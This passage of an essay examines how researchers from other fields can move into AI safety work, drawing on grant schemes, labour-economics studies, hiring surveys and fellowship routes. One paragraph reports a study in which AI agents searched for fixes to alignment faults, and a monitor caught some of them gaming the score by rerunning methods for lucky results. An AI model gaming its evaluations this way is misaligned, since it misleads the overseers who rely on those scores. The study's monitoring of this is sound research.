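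Two smaller schemes also fund research near the border between AI safety and other fields. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 for work on protecting systems such as healthcare, transport and financial markets. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes 11 grants worth more than $5 million, from funding calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. One went to Apollo Research, a specialist AI safety organisation, and another to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) for detecting dangerous proteins that mimic others. The biologist could use much of what she already knows on the Caltech project. Neither announcement gives evidence on whether recipients kept working in AI safety.

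Funders don't receive all the proposals they want, despite high demand for the Alignment Project. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving says it lacks promising applications for most of the work it would like to see. Its examples include policy advocacy in neglected countries and security software for AI developers. Starting an organisation usually requires leaving a job, whereas professors can respond to a call for research proposals while keeping theirs.

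### Paying for the move itself

Myers knew of no grant from a major scientific funder whose only purpose was to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. In AI safety, the charitable funder Coefficient Giving offers something close to this. Its *Career development and transition funding* pays for graduate study, unpaid internships, independent study and time to explore a new career. The scheme also covers other global catastrophic risks, especially biological ones. Applicants can live in any country and be at any career stage, and the proposal is at most 250 words. For several weeks from May 2026, Coefficient Giving assessed applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and its own transition grants.

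The scheme reduces switching costs directly. Coefficient Giving's examples of people it might fund include a recent physics PhD who spends six months learning machine learning and interpretability, and a computational biologist who spends four months learning to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The structural biologist's case is similar. A grant could cover her living costs while she retrained, but she would still have to find a job afterwards.

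Coefficient Giving features four grant recipients, all of whom now work on AI safety or closely related problems. Alexandra Souly, formerly a software engineer at Microsoft, used her grant for a master's degree in machine learning and has since spent two years testing AI safeguards and alignment at AISI. Robi Rahman moved from chemical engineering to the research group Epoch AI after a data science degree and four months of part-time study and internships, and later joined a technical governance team. Cecil Abungu moved from constitutional law into AI governance with one grant and used a second for a doctorate at Cambridge.

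The fourth, Bryce Cai, had studied chemistry and mathematics and co-founded a company that made biology software. He planned to spend his grant on introductory safety projects, but instead took an internship at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, where he tested how well AI agents could use protein-design tools. The internship led to a full-time job. Cai estimates that without the grant his move would have taken several months longer. Even in this case, which the funder chose as a success story, the grant seems to have sped up the move but may not have been necessary for it. A few months can still matter a good deal to someone who thinks only the next few years count.

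Funders tend to feature people whose moves went well, so we can't tell from these four how often recipients stay in the field. In its account of the scheme, Coefficient Giving doesn't say how many people applied, how many were funded, or how many later left the field. It tries to fund only people who can't get enough money elsewhere, which should make its grants more likely to change what people do, but it doesn't compare recipients with the applicants it turned down.

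The four also provide little evidence about established scientists. Souly and Rahman already had technical skills that AI safety organisations use, and Cai left a startup rather than his own laboratory. Coefficient Giving says it would pay for a professor of machine learning or another technical subject to spend a year's sabbatical exploring AI safety, but none of the recipients it features was a professor.

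## Whether early specialisation makes people less mobile

Economists can defend opposite predictions about whether choosing a subject early makes it harder to change fields later. If it does, letting students choose later might open AI safety to more people than retraining grants do, which help people undo a choice they may have made at 17.

Students who specialise early build up more skills that are useful in only one field, so they lose more by leaving it and should switch less. If Jones is right about the burden of knowledge, that loss has been growing. But students who choose early also know little about how well a field suits them, so more of them choose badly and later have a reason to switch. The studies that test these predictions cover students and graduates in general, and none has separate results for AI safety.

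### Learning a subject, and learning whether it suits you

Malamud (2009), in *Discovering One's Talent*, put both predictions into one model. A student takes N courses in total. She starts with n courses in each of k fields, then chooses one field and takes the remaining N − nk courses in it. Each course adds one unit of skill in its field. It also gives her a noisy signal of how well the field suits her, since a bad mark may reflect a bad teacher. Her return from working in a field is

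a × (match quality) + b × (skill in that field),

where a is the value of a better match and b is the value of one course's worth of skill.

When she chooses, she has taken equally many courses in every field, so she picks the one that seems to suit her best. At the end of her degree, she switches to the runner-up if

a × (m₂ − m₁) > b × (N − nk).

Here m₁ is her latest estimate of her match with the field she chose, and m₂ is her estimate for the runner-up. The right-hand side is the value of the skill she would lose.

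Malamud's simulations have two fields and 21 courses. Early choosers take two courses in each field before they choose, and late choosers take six. An early chooser who switches loses 17 courses' worth of skill, compared with nine for a late chooser. But two courses remove only a third of a student's uncertainty about a field, while six remove 60 per cent. If losing skills didn't matter, these settings imply that about 23 per cent of early choosers would switch at the end of their degrees, and 12 per cent of late choosers.

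As specific skills become more valuable, early and late choosers both switch less, but early choosers would lose nearly twice as much by switching. People also switch for reasons they couldn't have learned about in advance, such as a collapse in pay. If those were the only reasons, early choosers would switch less often than late ones. Comparing the two groups' switching rates therefore shows which of the two effects is stronger.

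### England and Scotland

English students usually choose one subject when they apply to university, while they are still at school, and most English universities make students who switch start again. Scottish students normally enter a broad faculty, take several subjects for two years, and then choose one. The difference goes back largely to laws of 1858 and 1889, so the modern job market can't have caused it. Graduates in the two countries spend about the same number of years in education, and similar shares of young people went to university when the graduates Malamud studied did.

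Malamud used administrative records to compare the degree subjects of 1980 graduates with their first jobs, sorting both into 12 broad fields. A physicist who became a programmer counted as a switcher. About 42 per cent of Scottish graduates worked outside their field. His preferred estimate for English graduates is about 6 percentage points higher.

That estimate allows for students who cross the border. An English student who is unsure what to study may go to Scotland for that reason, which would raise the Scottish switching rate. He therefore used where students had lived before university to predict which kind of degree they took. The gap between the countries was then larger than in a simple comparison.

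He also looked for the gap where the timing of choice could not have caused it. He found no clear difference between English and Welsh students, who choose their subject equally early. He also found none between people who took postgraduate degrees in England and in Scotland, where students in both countries must choose a specific course at the start. Scots don't seem less willing to change their minds in general, since 18 per cent of them changed subject during university, compared with 7 per cent of English students. The gap also appeared among engineers, whose degrees are very similar in the two countries, but there was no clear gap in health, business or education.

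The main remaining worry is that Scottish employers may care more about degree subjects, which would make Scottish graduates switch less regardless of when they chose their subject. *Breadth vs. Depth* (Malamud, 2010) analyses a survey of 1,455 graduates from the same year, in which 50 per cent of the English and 34 per cent of the Scots had switched. Adjusting for background and subject cut the gap to about 9 percentage points, and adjusting for the region where people worked removed it. But 87 per cent of the English group worked in England and 71 per cent of the Scots in Scotland, so the last adjustment may have removed the effect of education along with any effect of employers. The postgraduate comparison is some evidence against the employer explanation, because employers who cared more about degree subjects should have reduced switching among Scottish postgraduates too.

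The survey also followed earnings. In their first year of work, graduates who had switched earned about 7 per cent less than similar graduates who hadn't. Malamud found no difference between them six years after graduation, though his estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gap of about 5 per cent in either direction. He had expected switchers to catch up if each year of learning on the job adds less skill than the one before, because switchers start with less of the relevant skill. Average earnings in the two countries were also similar at both dates.

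Although their pay recovered, switchers were less likely to say that their degree had helped them get an interesting job. They were also about 6 points more likely to have moved to yet another occupational field by the sixth year. In Malamud's model, people with little specific skill lose less by moving again, which could explain the further moves, but some people may simply be restless.

### Why more switching can hide lock-in

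The English moved to other fields more than the Scots did, even though they had more skills to lose, which suggests that lost skills are not the main thing that keeps people in their fields. The English who moved also seem to have recovered their pay within six years. Both findings count against the simple claim that early specialisation traps people.

Malamud's results don't show that nobody was trapped. The switching rate depends on how many people chose the wrong field and what share of them leave it. Suppose 60 of every 100 English graduates chose badly and 48 of them left, while 45 of every 100 Scots chose badly and 42 left. The totals of 48 and 42 roughly match Malamud's, but the numbers who chose badly are invented. In this case the English switch more often, but 12 of them are stuck in the wrong field, compared with three Scots. Malamud couldn't observe who was in the wrong field,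 so his results fit this case as well as one in which nobody is stuck.

We also can't infer much from these results about people with doctorates. Both analyses focus on graduates who went straight into work and exclude those who went on to further study, more than a quarter of the graduates surveyed. A new graduate has spent three or four years at university, mostly on one subject if she is English. The structural biologist has spent another nine years since her first degree, and has a reputation and contacts that few 22-year-olds have.

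Malamud found no clear difference between England and Scotland in how often graduates chose a postgraduate degree in an unrelated subject, though in some of his estimates Scots were slightly more likely to do so. He suggests that undergraduate skills may matter more for further study than for a job in the same field. If so, early specialisation could make it harder for people to change research field while leaving them free to change occupation. The biologist's move would be closer to a change of research field, but the evidence that early specialisation makes this harder is one footnote about a result that was mostly not significant.

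Many of the switches in his data were probably easier than hers would be. Business, teaching and engineering all took in large numbers of graduates from unrelated subjects. People in his model also switch to a field they have already tried. Someone who dislikes risk will hesitate to leave a field she knows well for one she has barely tried, and this holds back early choosers more than late ones. Few established scientists have tried AI safety, so the same caution could keep them in their current fields even if most of their skills would transfer.

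### Skills that survive a move that still costs a lot

In a preliminary draft, *The Major Decision*, Bridet and Leighton (2015) tried to estimate how many people stay in the wrong field. They used a survey of Americans who graduated in 1993 and answered questions about their jobs ten years later. The survey data included every course the graduates had taken, so Bridet and Leighton could use the share of courses in each subject to estimate when each student had settled on one. Their main analysis covers science, engineering and business.

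In the raw data, American students who settled on a field a year later were about 1.5 percentage points less likely to be working in it ten years on. This looks like the opposite of the British result, probably because American students mostly choose when to specialise. Those who are sure of themselves do it early, so the late ones include many people who never found a subject they were confident about, and it isn't surprising that more of them left.

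To separate the effect of timing from the effect of confidence, Bridet and Leighton built a model in which each student has one best field and doesn't know which it is. For a job in field S, someone who has also studied field A has an effective stock of skills equal to

(education in S) + β × (education in A).

β measures transferability. A student earns a premium for working in the field that suits her best. If she changes field when she starts work, she pays a one-time cost, which varies from person to person. Bridet and Leighton then looked for the parameter values that best reproduced when students specialised, where they worked and what they earned.

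In the best fit, β was 0.90, so education from another field kept 90 per cent of its value. The premium for being in the right field was 20 per cent of earnings, but the average one-time cost of changing fields was 1.59 years of income. A graduate who paid that much would need about eight years of the premium to earn it back, even if she lost no skills.

They then simulated a system that makes every student choose a subject after a third of a year at university.

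| | Students choose when to specialise | Forced early choice |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate in their best field | 53% | 50% |
| Graduate in another field, then change | 24% | 20% |
| Graduate in another field and stay there | 23% | 30% |
| Share of mismatched graduates who change | 51% | 40% |

*Simulated outcomes in the model by Bridet and Leighton. The last row follows from the two above it.*

When people choose a field early, slightly more of them choose badly, and those who do are less likely to leave (lock-in). The share who stay in the wrong field rises by 7 percentage points. Only 3 more people in every 100 choose badly, so lock-in accounts for more than half of that rise. Average lifetime earnings fall by 1.5 per cent.

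Forced early choice reduces switching in Bridet and Leighton's simulation, but Malamud found that English graduates switched more than Scottish ones. Both results could be right if Scottish students learned more about themselves from two years of broad study than American students did from a few extra terms of mixed courses. Malamud's evidence on who switches more is better, because he observed people under both systems and Bridet and Leighton observed only one. Their simulation does add useful information about the people who stay.

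How best to help people move depends on whether they lose skills by moving or face a one-time cost. If skills don't transfer, a newcomer needs long training or a job that uses what she already knows. If they do transfer and the obstacle is a single large cost, a grant that covers her living expenses during a job search could be enough, with no subsidy afterwards. Coefficient Giving's transition grants make most sense in the second case.

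The data don't separate transferability from the one-time cost very well, however. Bridet and Leighton tried eleven other ways of measuring how well the model fitted, and nine of them gave a transferability of 0.66. The one-time cost ranged from 0.67 to 2.1 years of income. Among students with above-average entrance test scores, the group in the data most like future researchers, transferability was 0.70 and the cost was 3.3 years of income. These students seem to lose more on both counts when they move. The structural biologist's total switching cost in the worked example, 2.8 years of her present output, is at least within the range of these estimates.

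It is also not entirely clear what the one-time cost consists of. If the British switchers closed their 7 per cent pay gap steadily over six years, they lost only about a fifth of a year's pay. One reason this is lower than Bridet and Leighton's figure is that people tend to switch when their costs are low, so switchers have lower costs than average. Another is that Bridet and Leighton assume everyone discovers her best field as soon as she starts work, but this can take years, and some people never find out. In their model, a person who stays in the wrong field out of ignorance appears to face a high cost of leaving. They acknowledge that their cost reflects this slow discovery as well as retraining and lost experience. A grant would not help someone who has never considered another field, though a short trial of one might.

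### Changing subject at the start of a doctorate

Doctoral admissions are a useful place to look for lock-in among future researchers, because applicants have specialised but have little reputation to lose. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at one large American public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5 per cent of them, the applicant was trying to enter a different field from their most recent degree.

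They measured the size of each pivot using published estimates of how much the vocabulary of research abstracts differs between two fields. The distance is 0 when the fields are the same and can't exceed 1. A move from computer hardware to computer theory scores 0.07, one from physics to astronomy 0.32 and one from psychology to neuroscience 0.64. The average pivot was 0.305.

They compared applicants to the same programme in the same year, adjusting for grades, test scores, research experience and other characteristics. Each increase of 1 in distance was associated with a fall of 2.6 percentage points in the chance of admission. The average pivot was a distance of 0.305, which implies a fall of about 0.8 points from a baseline of 15 per cent. A grade average 0.06 lower on a four-point scale was associated with the same fall. Having taken part in an undergraduate research programme was associated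 with a chance of admission 8 points higher, a difference ten times as large as the average pivot's penalty.

The adjustments can't remove every difference between applicants. Those who pivoted further had somewhat lower grades and may have been weaker in ways the records don't show. Xiang and colleagues therefore also looked at 9,575 applications from people who applied to more than one programme in the same year. In this group, the estimated penalty was a little smaller and no longer statistically significant, although it was significant under their two other measures of a pivot.

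A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field may offset most of the penalty. The average pivot was associated with a fall of 1.07 points in the chance of admission for applicants without such a recommendation, compared with 0.27 points for those with one. This difference isn't statistically significant under the main measure, but it is under both alternatives. Even if the pattern is real, the committee may be responding to the applicant's experience rather than the letter, since a biology student can usually get a good reference from a machine-learning researcher only by working with one.

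The penalty after admission looks more serious. At any given time, students who had made the average pivot were graduating at a rate 10.7 per cent lower than those who hadn't pivoted. If 30 per cent of the remaining students would normally graduate in a particular year, about 27 per cent of the pivoters would. The true reduction could plausibly be anything from 1 to 19 per cent. A lower rate may mean that pivoters take longer, that more of them never finish, or both. Pivoters published about as much as other students, were cited about as often, and were no more likely to be among the top fifth of their year.

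That last result warrants caution because the team matched students to their publications by name and counted the 28 per cent with no author record as having published nothing. Some of these students may have published under another version of their name, which would make a real difference harder to detect.

All these figures come from one university, and others may treat pivoters differently. The results after admission cover only people who enrolled. If committees admit a pivoter only when she has some unusual strength, the average applicant who changed field would do worse than these students did. People with unsettled interests may also be more likely both to change field and to leave a doctorate, in which case changing field isn't what causes them to leave.

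The admission penalty is small enough that a student who has specialised for three or four years can still apply to another field with nearly the same chance of success, and two in five applicants do. Although the study can't count students who wanted to change and didn't apply, it gives little reason to think that the choice of a first degree keeps many able people out of another field. If specialisation does keep people out, it probably does so during or after the doctorate, when researchers face the larger penalties that Hill and colleagues measured.

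### Specialising in AI safety from the start

The same reasoning applies to undergraduates who specialise in AI safety itself. None of these studies followed anyone into that field, so applying their findings to it is inference.

A student who spends her degree on safety projects gains the skills several years before somebody who arrives from biology, which matters most if the next few years are the important ones. She meets people who can recommend her, and she won't have to change fields if she applies for a doctorate in AI safety. She also learns whether the work suits her. In Malamud's model, a student has some reason to try the field she is least sure about, because she can stay if it goes well and leave if it doesn't. AI safety fits that description well, since hardly anyone knows at 18 whether they would be good at it.

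This argument depends on people being able to leave the field without losing much of their training. Suppose two students each take 21 courses. The first takes 17 in programming, statistics and machine learning and four on safety, while the second takes nine in those general subjects and 12 on safety. If both end up in ordinary software jobs, the first loses the use of four courses and the second of 12. For the first student, specialising in AI safety mostly means learning general skills by working on safety problems, so she risks little. A student who mainly learns one year's policy debates, or how to use one evaluation tool, risks much more.

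Her methods may also go out of date. If she spends two years mastering a technique for studying the inside of language models and researchers then abandon it, she loses the value of that skill whether she stays or leaves. This doesn't lock her in, because a worthless skill gives her no reason to stay. Lock-in is more likely if the technique remains valuable only to a few safety organisations.

The job market is a more immediate risk. The field is small and competition for its posts is severe, so even a well-prepared student could find no opening, especially if a large funder cut back in the year she graduated. Malamud notes that, other things being equal, late specialisation is better when the labour market is volatile. British graduates seemed to switch fields more often during the recessions of the early 1980s and early 1990s, so people can leave a field when they have to. If the 7 per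 cent pay gap is any guide, a graduate with general technical skills could probably recover from a forced switch.

She can reduce these risks by copying the Scottish system. She could take a broad technical degree and try two kinds of safety work, perhaps an interpretability project one summer and a governance placement the next, before committing to either. She would reach the research frontier a little later, but with a better idea of where she is useful. This advice applies less to someone who is already confident, and even less to anyone who thinks the important decisions will come within three years.

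Tracking these students wouldn't by itself show whether specialising early had been good for them. Like the Americans Bridet and Leighton studied, they choose when to commit, and the most certain will probably commit first. If they stay in AI safety longer than people who joined later, they may be stuck, or they may have known from the start what they wanted to do.

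## Which skills carry over into AI safety work

Bridet and Leighton's model uses a single number for how much education survives a change of field, whichever fields a graduate moves between. In practice, the amount must depend on the move. A carpenter who becomes a cabinet maker keeps most of his skills, while one who becomes a baker keeps few. Gathmann and Schönberg (2008), who give this example in *How General is Human Capital?*, argue that much of what people learn at work is task-specific, so it is useful in any job that includes the same tasks. On this view, the structural biologist should worry less about how far biology is from computer science than about how many of her present tasks she would still do in AI safety.

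The best measurements of this effect cover German workers in general. The evidence on AI safety comes mostly from job adverts and interviews with employers, which show what employers want but not how well their hires perform.

### Measuring the overlap between jobs

Four German surveys between 1979 and 1999 each covered 30,000 employees and recorded which of 19 tasks, such as repairing, teaching or planning, their work included. Gathmann and Schönberg used the answers to work out what share of workers in each of 64 occupations did each task. They then calculated the distance between occupations with the formula Hill and colleagues used for pivot size, with tasks in place of journals. Paper-making and printing were almost identical, with a distance of 0.002, while banking and unskilled construction work were the furthest apart, at about 0.93.

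How far the biologist is from AI safety work depends a good deal on whether the distance is measured by tasks or by journals. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of structural biologists design experiments, 90 per cent analyse data, 90 per cent do laboratory work and 40 per cent write programs, and that the figures for people who test AI models are 90, 90, 0 and 100 per cent. The distance between the two jobs is then only 0.22. Measured by journals, her pivot size would be close to 1 if she studied the inside of language models. The example shows how a researcher can change her reading almost completely while still doing much the same tasks.

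To see whether task distance affects careers, Gathmann and Schönberg used social security records up to 2001 to follow West German men who started work in or after 1975. When these men changed occupation, their new work was much more similar to their old work than if they had moved at random. The distance they moved also fell with experience. Among graduates, ten years of work reduced it by 0.16, compared with an average distance between occupations of 0.24. Rising switching costs would produce this pattern, but so would people gradually finding work that suits them.

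The study's estimates for workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed give a better idea of the cost of switching, because those workers hadn't chosen to leave. Graduates who have to change occupation after ten years lose about 12 per cent of their pay if they find very similar work, and about 30 per cent if the new work is very different. Roughly 10 percentage points of the loss come from skills that are useful only in the old occupation, so they lose that much however similar the new work is. The rest depends on how much the tasks overlap. These figures leave out any loss from doing work that suits them less well, and the workers still had some choice about where to go next.

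In the 2008 draft of *How general is human capital?*, Gathmann and Schönberg estimated that task-specific skills account for at least 40 per cent of graduates' wage growth from experience. In the published version (2010), they put the contribution of these skills to overall wage growth at up to 52 per cent.

A list of 19 broad tasks leaves out too much to compare research jobs well. A biologist and an interpretability researcher both analyse data, but each would miss errors that the other would notice. The pivot penalty suggests that this specialist knowledge matters. Task distance therefore probably understates how hard the biologist's move would be, while the distance between journals overstates it.

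### Four kinds of safety work

| Work | Main tasks | Earlier careers that share them | What newcomers usually have to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on models | Designing tests, writing research code, training models, interpreting noisy results | Machine learning, experimental physics, computational biology | How language models work, deep-learning software, which questions are worth asking |
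| Mathematical theory | Stating a problem precisely, proving results, finding counterexamples | Pure mathematics, theoretical computer science, economic theory | Enough machine learning to know whether an assumption fits real models |
| Software and security engineering | Building reliable systems, running experiments at scale, controlling access, detecting intrusions | Software, infrastructure, cybersecurity | How companies train and run models, and how AI agents can misuse their access |
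| Governance | Analysing rules, writing briefings, advising officials, negotiating | Law, the civil service, public policy | How AI systems work, or how government works, depending on background |

Employers say most about experimental work. MATS Research, which runs a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found a strong preference for "Iterators", people who can quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. Its 2024 report, *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, had already found that the large AI companies wanted experienced Iterators to clear a backlog of experiments. The biologist knows how to design a controlled experiment, but she would have to learn to write the code for one. Anthropic's Python interviews would test her coding before she had much chance to show her other skills.

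The interviewees also wanted "research taste", the ability to pick promising questions and decide what to do first without constant guidance. Some of this probably carries over, since after nine years the biologist should recognise a project that is too big or an experiment that can't settle anything. But she wouldn't know which questions about language models others have already tried and abandoned, and a programming course wouldn't teach her that.

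Experienced scientists know how to lead work independently. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that the main difficulty was finding people who could do this. A candidate's track record could come from years of professional experience or from a few impressive projects. A postdoc who has planned a study and seen it through to publication has such a record, though someone who hires in AI safety may struggle to judge her papers.

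Hiring surveys contain much less about mathematical theory, probably because few organisations hire for it. The Alignment Project's grants to economists and mathematicians show that theorists can start with the methods they already have. A theorist's switching cost may therefore be low, but her work may have little value if she chooses a problem for its elegance. A proof about an idealised learner helps only if real models resemble that learner closely enough, and she needs to know some machine learning to judge whether they do.

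Software engineers have the opposite problem, because they can do much of the work immediately but may not have access to it. According to MATS Research, AI companies separate safety research from implementation, the work of building safety measures into their products. An engineer doing implementation has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Nobody can practise this outside such a company, and the companies mostly fill these posts with their own engineers. An engineer already working on another of the company's products can therefore move into implementation much more easily than an equally good engineer at a bank. Nonprofits also need experienced engineers. METR, for example, requires eight years of experience for an infrastructure post.

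Field names are a particularly poor guide to how easily someone can move into AI governance. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), based on answers from 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI, several respondents said that a course or fellowship could teach talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, enough about AI for jobs outside technical research. The advice for people entering policy work without a policy background was to get one to three years of general policy experience. A machine-learning researcher may therefore need years to prepare for AI policy work, compared with months for a civil servant who has never studied AI.

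MATS Research reached a similar conclusion, though from only a few governance interviews. Many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how officials make policy, and they can't learn the informal side of policymaking by reading. They also need to explain technical matters to non-experts and build relationships with people who disagree with them.

Many posts combine several kinds of work, so a newcomer may have most of the skills an employer requires and still lack one. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* counted how often employers asked for particular skills together. Of 44 posts that required legal skills, 27 also required policy skills, 25 required research skills and 19 required both, so only 11 would have suited a lawyer with neither. Almost half the posts in policy, software engineering and data also required research skills, which should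 help a scientist who is willing to do more than pure research.

Management skills may transfer better than any others. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* argues that project managers, people managers and executive coaches can become excellent research managers without being great researchers. 80,000 Hours also thinks someone who has managed and expanded a team of more than 30 people could be very useful at a safety organisation without much direct experience of AI. If this is right, a professor who runs a large laboratory may have more to offer than you would expect from her publications.

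### Four people who moved

Neel Nanda moved from mathematics into AI safety at the start of his career, before he had a reputation in mathematics to lose. He finished a degree in pure mathematics at Cambridge in 2020, spent about a year on internships at three AI safety groups, and then joined Anthropic to work on interpretability. He now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Interpretability researchers describe the inside of a model with linear algebra, which he already knew, but he had to learn machine learning and how to run experiments.

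Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, took leave from his professorship at the University of Texas in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. Within about five months, he had described a way to watermark a model's text with a hidden statistical signal that anyone with the right key can detect. The method uses ideas about randomness from cryptography, a subject close to his own. An OpenAI engineer built the prototype, so Aaronson didn't have to become a software engineer first. He stayed for two years and had a professorship to return to.

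Two of the people whose moves Coefficient Giving helped to fund came from more distant fields. At Epoch AI, Robi Rahman, the chemical engineer who retrained in data science, probably still benefited from his earlier quantitative training but had little use for his knowledge of chemical plants. Cecil Abungu could still use his training as a constitutional lawyer in AI governance, where he needed to analyse what institutions may do and how to constrain them, but he had to learn about a new technology and the policy debates around it.

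The two who spent the least time preparing had either very little to unlearn or a job that needed exactly what they knew. But these are only four people, and they are known because their moves succeeded. Their cases show that people can enter from distant fields in a few months to a few years, but not how likely they are to succeed.

### When experience goes out of date

A newcomer's disadvantage depends partly on how long the skills of people already in the field stay useful. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, studied this by comparing US online job adverts from 2007 and 2019. They counted a skill as new if it appeared in at least 1,000 adverts in 2019 and was either absent or at least 20 times rarer in 2007. By 2019, 47 per cent of computer and mathematical jobs required at least one new skill, compared with less than 20 per cent in fields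 such as education and law. In computing and engineering, about 41 per cent of adverts asked for a new skill, whether the job was for a beginner or for someone with more than 12 years' experience.

Deming and Noray describe the effect on pay as a race between learning and obsolescence. In year t of a career, a worker earns

w × [H + (t − 1) × a] × (1 − Δ)ᵗ⁻¹,

where w is the career's basic wage, H is what she learned in education, a is what she learns in a year at work, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year.

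Suppose H is 1 and a is 0.2. After ten years, a worker has learned three times as much as a new graduate. If 2 per cent of tasks are new each year, she is still about 2.5 times as productive as the graduate. If 10 per cent are new, they are almost equally productive, because two-thirds of what she knows is no longer useful.

Real earnings change less dramatically. American computer science and engineering graduates earn about 45 per cent more than graduates in most other subjects early in their careers, and 33 per cent more by the age of 50, although their pay still rises with age. Their lead shrinks because of the jobs rather than the degrees, since graduates of those subjects who work in other occupations see their lead grow.

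If the skills required in AI safety change as quickly as those in computing, a newcomer has less to catch up on than the length of established researchers' careers suggests. Someone who spent three years learning to study models that nobody uses any more may be only slightly ahead of a person who starts today. The biologist may also be giving up less than she thinks, because the skills required of life scientists in the adverts changed more than average, though less than those in computing. But she would have to keep learning after she moved, and any lead she gained over later arrivals would be short-lived.

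This applies best to tools and techniques. Judgement about experiments and knowledge of how a government works probably last much longer. Skills in law change slowly, which suggests that experienced people in governance may keep their advantage for many years. Deming and Noray's adverts also can't show how quickly skills change within AI safety, because the field would have been too small to see in their data.

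### What AI assistants do to the cost of entry

AI assistants could lower the biologist's switching cost by writing code for her and explaining unfamiliar papers. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ryan Kidd of MATS discusses how coding agents are beginning to lower the engineering barrier to AI research. Someone who understands experiments but programs slowly should benefit a lot.

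The MATS Research interviews, on which Kidd also advised, suggest that AI assistants may still make it harder to get hired. Employers said senior engineers used AI tools far more effectively because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, while junior engineers often accepted it and somebody had to rewrite it later. The organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, and to place more weight on judgement. A newcomer may therefore learn to produce a working experiment sooner but find that employers no longer pay much for that ability.

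The clearest evidence on what automation can already do comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and Berkeley. They asked teams of five AI agents to fix ten faults in small language models, one at a time, including deception and a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor and saw its score. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours in total.

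Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven faults. The agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea for all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, so Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. The scoring made a single attempt especially risky. Each test measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved, and the overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method did well on two tests but slightly worsened the result on a third, it scored zero. Only the agents could see a zero and correct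 the method. For three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without also damaging the model's general abilities.

Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. For faults that existing tests can measure, a researcher with a few years' experience may therefore add little by suggesting where to start. The agents are also cheap. At the study's rate of $4 an hour each, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model use, not counting processors, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

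The result doesn't extend to research whose success is hard to measure, and the 28 participants may not have been the field's strongest researchers. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. The tests matter because methods that agents developed against only one test didn't work more generally. Somebody also has to watch for cheating, which an AI monitor found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had rerun the same method to try for a better score by chance, a trick that experimental scientists from any field should recognise.

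The biologist could easily lose more from her AI safety work becoming less valuable than she gains from learning faster. In the worked example, she broke even in the sixth year. If AI assistants raised her transferability from 40 to 60 per cent and cut her learning time from three years to two, she would break even in the fourth. But if they also reduced the value of her fully skilled work in AI safety by a fifth, from 1.5 to 1.2, she would not break even until the ninth. These numbers are illustrative and rest on the doubtful assumption that AI leaves the value of her work in biology unchanged.

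She can partly protect herself by choosing tasks that the agents in the study didn't do. To design a test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, she has to decide what counts as real help, and nobody can score that decision automatically. Assistants could weaken this advantage too, because a machine-learning engineer can ask one to explain the biology. They are probably a weaker substitute for her years in a laboratory, where she has learned which steps in a written procedure usually go wrong.

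## Who has entered AI safety, and by what routes

Job adverts and interviews with employers show what the structural biologist would need to learn, but not whether people like her get in. The best evidence on that comes from fellowships, in which newcomers spend a few months doing research under an experienced mentor. This evidence is about AI safety itself, unlike the studies of German workers and American doctoral applicants, but it is much weaker because nearly all of it comes from programmes reporting on their own graduates.

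### From first contact to a job

People who enter AI safety usually hear about it from a book, a podcast or a friend, and then take an introductory course, such as one of BlueDot's. Those who want to do technical work may add a programming course like ARENA, which teaches machine-learning engineering for safety research. The next step is a mentored fellowship, followed by a job, a doctorate or a grant for independent research.

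People from other fields can join at several of these points. Introductory courses assume little knowledge of AI, and many fellowships accept people who have never worked in machine learning. A software engineer or civil servant whose skills already fit can apply for jobs straight after a course. The economists who won Alignment Project grants needed neither a fellowship nor a new job. The biologist would probably have to take a course before applying for a fellowship. MATS, which runs one of the best-known fellowships, tells applicants that they should already be familiar with the main accounts of how AI could do harm. It also wants people who are committed to reducing that harm, not just to a career in AI.

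MATS has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. In its 12-week summer programme, most fellows work on their own research project, which they agree with their mentor in the first few weeks. A research manager checks on their progress and helps when a project stalls. Fellows write a research plan and present a poster at the end. About three-quarters then continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, so the extension accounts for about 60 per cent of the time fellows spend at MATS.

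This route is fairly slow. Someone who applied by the January 2026 deadline would get a decision in March or April, start in June and finish the main programme in August. The extension begins about two weeks later and would end between March and September 2027, 14 to 20 months after she applied. Six months of preparation before applying would bring the total to between 20 and 26 months. Someone who thinks only the next three years matter would spend much of that time entering the field, although fellows do real research during the programme.

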